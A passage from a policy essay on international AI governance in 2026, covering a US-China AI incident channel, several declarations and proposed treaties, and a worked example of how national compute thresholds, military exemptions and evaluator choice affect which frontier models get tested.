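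Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said then that he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The summit's results on AI were procedural. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, and the White House both announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it cites thought such working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

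The US-China alert channel for AI incidents is useful only if the two governments use it, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November dialogue to cover testing methods as well as the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Unless the two governments have settled these points in private, each can decide for itself what to report, and neither would break a promise by reporting nothing.

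After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had made a more specific commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment would cover military uses, which the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both leave out. But Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to "major" ones, which leaves each army to decide which decisions are major. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions.

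| Text | Who signed or agreed | What binds them | Who decides compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first | A voluntary promise | Each company |
| G20 ministers' principles (September 2026) | G20 ministers | Nothing enforceable | Each government |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing, because it only makes requests | Nobody |
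| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | United States and China | A political promise to talk | Each government |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | 9 countries and 9 companies | Political commitments | National authorities |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Undecided |

### One training run, two thresholds

Leaving standards to national authorities matters most when two authorities disagree. Suppose an agreement requires an outside evaluator to test any model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, but lets governments adapt that threshold. Country A keeps it, and country B raises its own to 10^27. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the model needs outside testing under A's rules but not under B's.

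If the rule depends on where training takes place, the developer can avoid the test by renting a data centre in B. Its office and staff can stay in A, because engineers there can control the run over a network and download the finished model. If each country counts only the operations on its own territory, the developer can also split the run, doing just under 10^26 operations in A and the remaining 4 × 10^26 or so in B, and stay below both thresholds.

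A rule based on the place of sale prevents this, because the developer must have the model tested before selling it in A, wherever it trained the model. It can still sell the untested model in B. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people in A can download them without a sale. To cover this, A's law would have to treat a free download as a sale.

The test may also come too late, or not at all if the developer keeps the model for its own use. Burnham mainly fears AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, and such AI would arise inside a company before any sale.

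The third possibility is to attach the rule to the developer's home state. A developer from A must then have its models tested even if it trains them in B, much as Americans need a licence to service advanced chip plants in China. But a developer from B can train the same model without testing it and sell it in A. The developer from A could respond by giving a subsidiary in B control of the training run. Google and TikTok changed their lead privacy regulator in a similar way, by shifting responsibility to Irish companies. The developer could instead ask its own government to adopt B's threshold, so that it can compete on equal terms.

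| What the developer does | Rule on place of training | Rule on place of sale | Rule on home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A, trains in A, sells in A | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| From A, trains in B, sells in A | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| From B, trains in B, sells in A | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
| From A, trains in A, uses the model only internally | Tested | Not tested | Tested |
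| From B, trains in B, uses the model only internally | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Country A could apply all three rules at once, which would cover every model except the one in the last row. That would be enough for most consumer harms, but not for a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, because A cannot regulate a model that a company from B trains and keeps in B.

### The same run with a military exemption

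Now suppose both countries keep the threshold at 10^26, but the agreement lets each government exempt work it considers vital to national security. B's defence ministry pays for the run and exempts it.

If the testing rule depends on where a model is trained, no outsider tests the model. If it depends on where the model is sold, no test is required while only B's armed forces use it. If the developer later sells a civilian version in A, A can insist on a test then, unless the agreement requires A to honour B's exemption. If the rule depends on the developer's home state, a developer from B would not have to undergo the test. A developer from A would still be bound by A's law while working for B's army, but B would be unlikely to give A's evaluator access to the project.

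This exemption is wider than B's higher threshold, which exempted runs only up to 10^27 operations. The exemption would also cover a run of 10^28. Because the threshold was public, other governments could see what B had exempted and respond, but they may never learn of a secret military run.

Drafters could narrow the exemption to work done exclusively for defence or national security, as in the AI Act. A model with a civilian version would then no longer be exempt. An agreement could also require governments to report the existence and size of an exempt run, but not its purpose. Under either change, B could still refuse the test itself.

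### The same run with a free choice of evaluator

In the last version, both countries use the 10^26 threshold and neither exempts anything, but a developer may choose any evaluator its government accepts. Because B accepts every evaluator, each row of the table that involves a test in B now counts as tested, and B has complied fully.

How much safer testing makes anyone depends on the evaluator. Suppose developers train 50 models above the threshold and five have a dangerous flaw. A careful evaluator takes three months and finds four of the five, while a quick one takes two weeks and finds one. If every developer picks the quick evaluator, four dangerous models get through instead of one, but the official record still shows 50 models tested out of 50. Downs and colleagues used the example of orchestras to illustrate this problem with compliance figures.

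A developer may prefer the quick evaluator in good faith, since a delay of two and a half months can lose it customers. Concern for its reputation or pressure from an insurer might lead it to choose a slower one. Under a rule on place of sale, country A can refuse reports from evaluators it doesn't trust. Under the other two rules, B's list determines which evaluators are accepted for any developer that trains or settles there. A shared list of approved evaluators would solve much of this, and the Paris Declaration's promise of common evaluation methods could be a step towards one. Assigning an evaluator to each model, instead of letting the developer choose, would go further.

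### How stricter proposals would treat country B

Researchers have proposed treaties that leave less to each country. They would deal with B in very different ways.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether those regulations and their enforcement met a common minimum. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In the example, B could keep its threshold of 10^27, but the organisation could withhold certification, and B's companies would lose customers in A.

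This design sensibly lets governments choose their own methods while somebody else judges the result. The threat behind it resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. Customs officers enforcing that ban could identify a cylinder of methyl bromide or a refrigerator, but AI now contributes to so many goods and services that a ban on all of them would amount to a general embargo. A small country might fear such an embargo, but few governments would impose one on the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so B's military run would be exempt.

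The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), is stricter about individual runs. It would set a computing threshold above which developers need close oversight, with audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise these audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. B could not exempt a run of 5 × 10^26 operations merely by raising its own threshold. But if institutes elsewhere could not stop a run in B that B's own institute wanted to continue, the network would have the same weakness as the Paris Declaration when the home authority is lenient.

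The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted the most restrictive of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The run in the example is 500 times the limit, so neither A nor B could allow it.

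Such a ban leaves little room for a military exemption, because a secret army project could create exactly what the ban is meant to prevent. It would also stop work that companies already do, since the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models, 10^25 floating-point operations, is ten times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that new AI development methods could make it less effective.

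### Verification, reservations and exit

Any of these treaties would need a way to find out what countries are doing. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. This is fairly practical because large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can look for this equipment, as chemical weapons inspectors look at factories. But finding out what a chip has been computing is harder than confirming that it exists, and a government with a legal right to refuse inspections, like the one Congress gave the US president for chemical plants, could keep its most important sites closed.

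A reservation that replaced the 10^26 threshold with 10^27 would do exactly what B did in the example. If the treaty said nothing about reservations, an ordinary objection by other countries would not stop B from using its own threshold. A frontier AI treaty should probably forbid reservations to the threshold and to inspections, but could safely allow them on matters such as the language of reports. Even then, a country could write exceptions into national law, as the United States and India did for chemical weapons.

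An exit clause is harder to design, because countries may refuse to join without one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 72 days. If an AI agreement had the same notice period, a country that secretly started the run on the day it gave notice would have its model almost three weeks before its obligations ended.

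A longer notice period would give other governments more time to react, particularly if inspections continued until the last day. The treaty could also require a departing country to return chips it had received as a member, or to keep them shut down. These terms would make leaving less attractive, and joining somewhat less attractive too. They would be hard to enforce because the country would already have the chips.

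### The case for local discretion

One argument for leaving decisions to national authorities is speed. News of the escaped models broke in July 2026, and governments had signed the Call for Control by September and the Paris Declaration by November. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, is still not in force after more than two years. Computing thresholds can also go out of date quickly. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing, a dangerous model that once took 10^27 operations will take 10^26, and may fall below a threshold that used to cover it. A national authority can lower its threshold within weeks, while a treaty amendment may take years.

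Governments signed quickly in Paris partly because they left the hardest work for later, and they still have to write the common framework for evaluation. A treaty can let an expert body change the threshold unless members object, so that it keeps up with the technology without leaving everything to its members. That would be faster than a formal amendment, although a body that decides by consensus could be as slow as the Wassenaar Arrangement.

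Differences between legal systems are a better reason for some flexibility. An inspector might need a warrant to enter an American data centre, as a chemical weapons inspector may need one to enter an American factory. Countries also have different laws on trade secrets and liability, and some have regulators that others lack. These differences don't require different safety standards. A treaty could let each government decide how an evaluator gets access to a model, while specifying what the evaluator must be able to examine and what the report must contain.

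National differences also leave room for experiment. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model will evade human control, and several institutes trying different methods should learn faster than one. If Japan's institute found a dangerous behaviour that Britain's test had missed, Britain could adopt the Japanese test. The American delay over surveillance software shows that one country's reluctance can lead to a better rule for everyone. Still, countries learn from each other only if they publish results that others can compare. The Paris repository would help, but its exception for sensitive findings could keep out the most instructive ones. And if developers can choose which institute tests their models, the easiest test may spread instead of the best.

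The most important argument is that insisting on a common standard may keep out both the United States and China. The United States rejects global rules, and China stayed out of both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. An agreement among the other countries would leave out most frontier development. In the earlier model of ten countries, this would be a treaty with many members that covers few units.

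Loose wording may not bring the two countries in either. The Paris Declaration gives governments about as much freedom as they could ask for by leaving standards to national authorities, yet neither country signed it. The Council of Europe obtained the American signature by making its rules on companies flexible, but the United States has not ratified the agreement. These cases don't prove that a strict agreement would do as well, but they do suggest that Washington objects to common oversight as such, and that further concessions on wording would achieve little. The two governments have accepted a narrow arrangement with each other. Building on the alert channel, for example by agreeing which incidents they must report, may therefore be more realistic than trying to attract them to a wider text with more exceptions.

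### The case against it

Computing is unusually easy to relocate because an AI developer can rent capacity abroad, while a chip company that wants to avoid export rules has to move machines and engineers. American officials already treat this as a problem. According to AsiaOne, in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

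However, country B's threshold of 10^27 operations makes no immediate difference if a developer cannot rent a data centre there large enough for a run of 5 × 10^26. Such a data centre needs a huge supply of chips and electricity, and takes a long time to build. The objection is therefore strongest against opt-outs by the few countries that host large data centres or could soon attract them. Countries that supply the chips could also refuse to sell them to a country with a lax threshold, as the certification proposal envisages.

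Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model in any country. Users can also remove its safeguards, a risk that the signatories acknowledged in Paris. If B lets a company publish an untested model, A's residents can get it the same day despite A's stricter test, so the weakest national rule determines the level of protection in every country.

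Common rules would not remove this danger. Even if every country tested models at 10^26 operations, a tested model could still leak, and someone could strip out its safeguards. But a common test would give governments a chance to find dangerous abilities before a model is published. After that, they can do little about them. National discretion is easier to defend for models that stay on a company's own servers, where the company can correct or withdraw them.

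Secret military projects may be the hardest problem to solve. A government that exempts its armed forces can build a model that would be illegal for a company, and rivals that suspect this have a reason to do the same. Defenders of the exemption can reply that the alternative is usually no agreement at all. European governments refused to give up control of national security even in a human rights convention, and an agreement that covers only civilian developers still makes civilian models safer. This defence is reasonable when most of the risk comes from commercial products, but it weakens as armies and intelligence agencies come to use the same frontier models, because a company could then do its riskiest work under a government contract. A promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions, like the one Bessent described, limits how an army uses a model but not how dangerous a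 model it may build.

Finally, one country's choice may harm people in another. If B's untested model helps criminals attack hospitals in A, patients in A suffer because of a threshold they had no vote on. The Paris signatories partly recognised this when they agreed that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. For moderate harms, compensation and early warnings could work well enough, and B might tighten its threshold once its developers had to pay. Neither would help after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.
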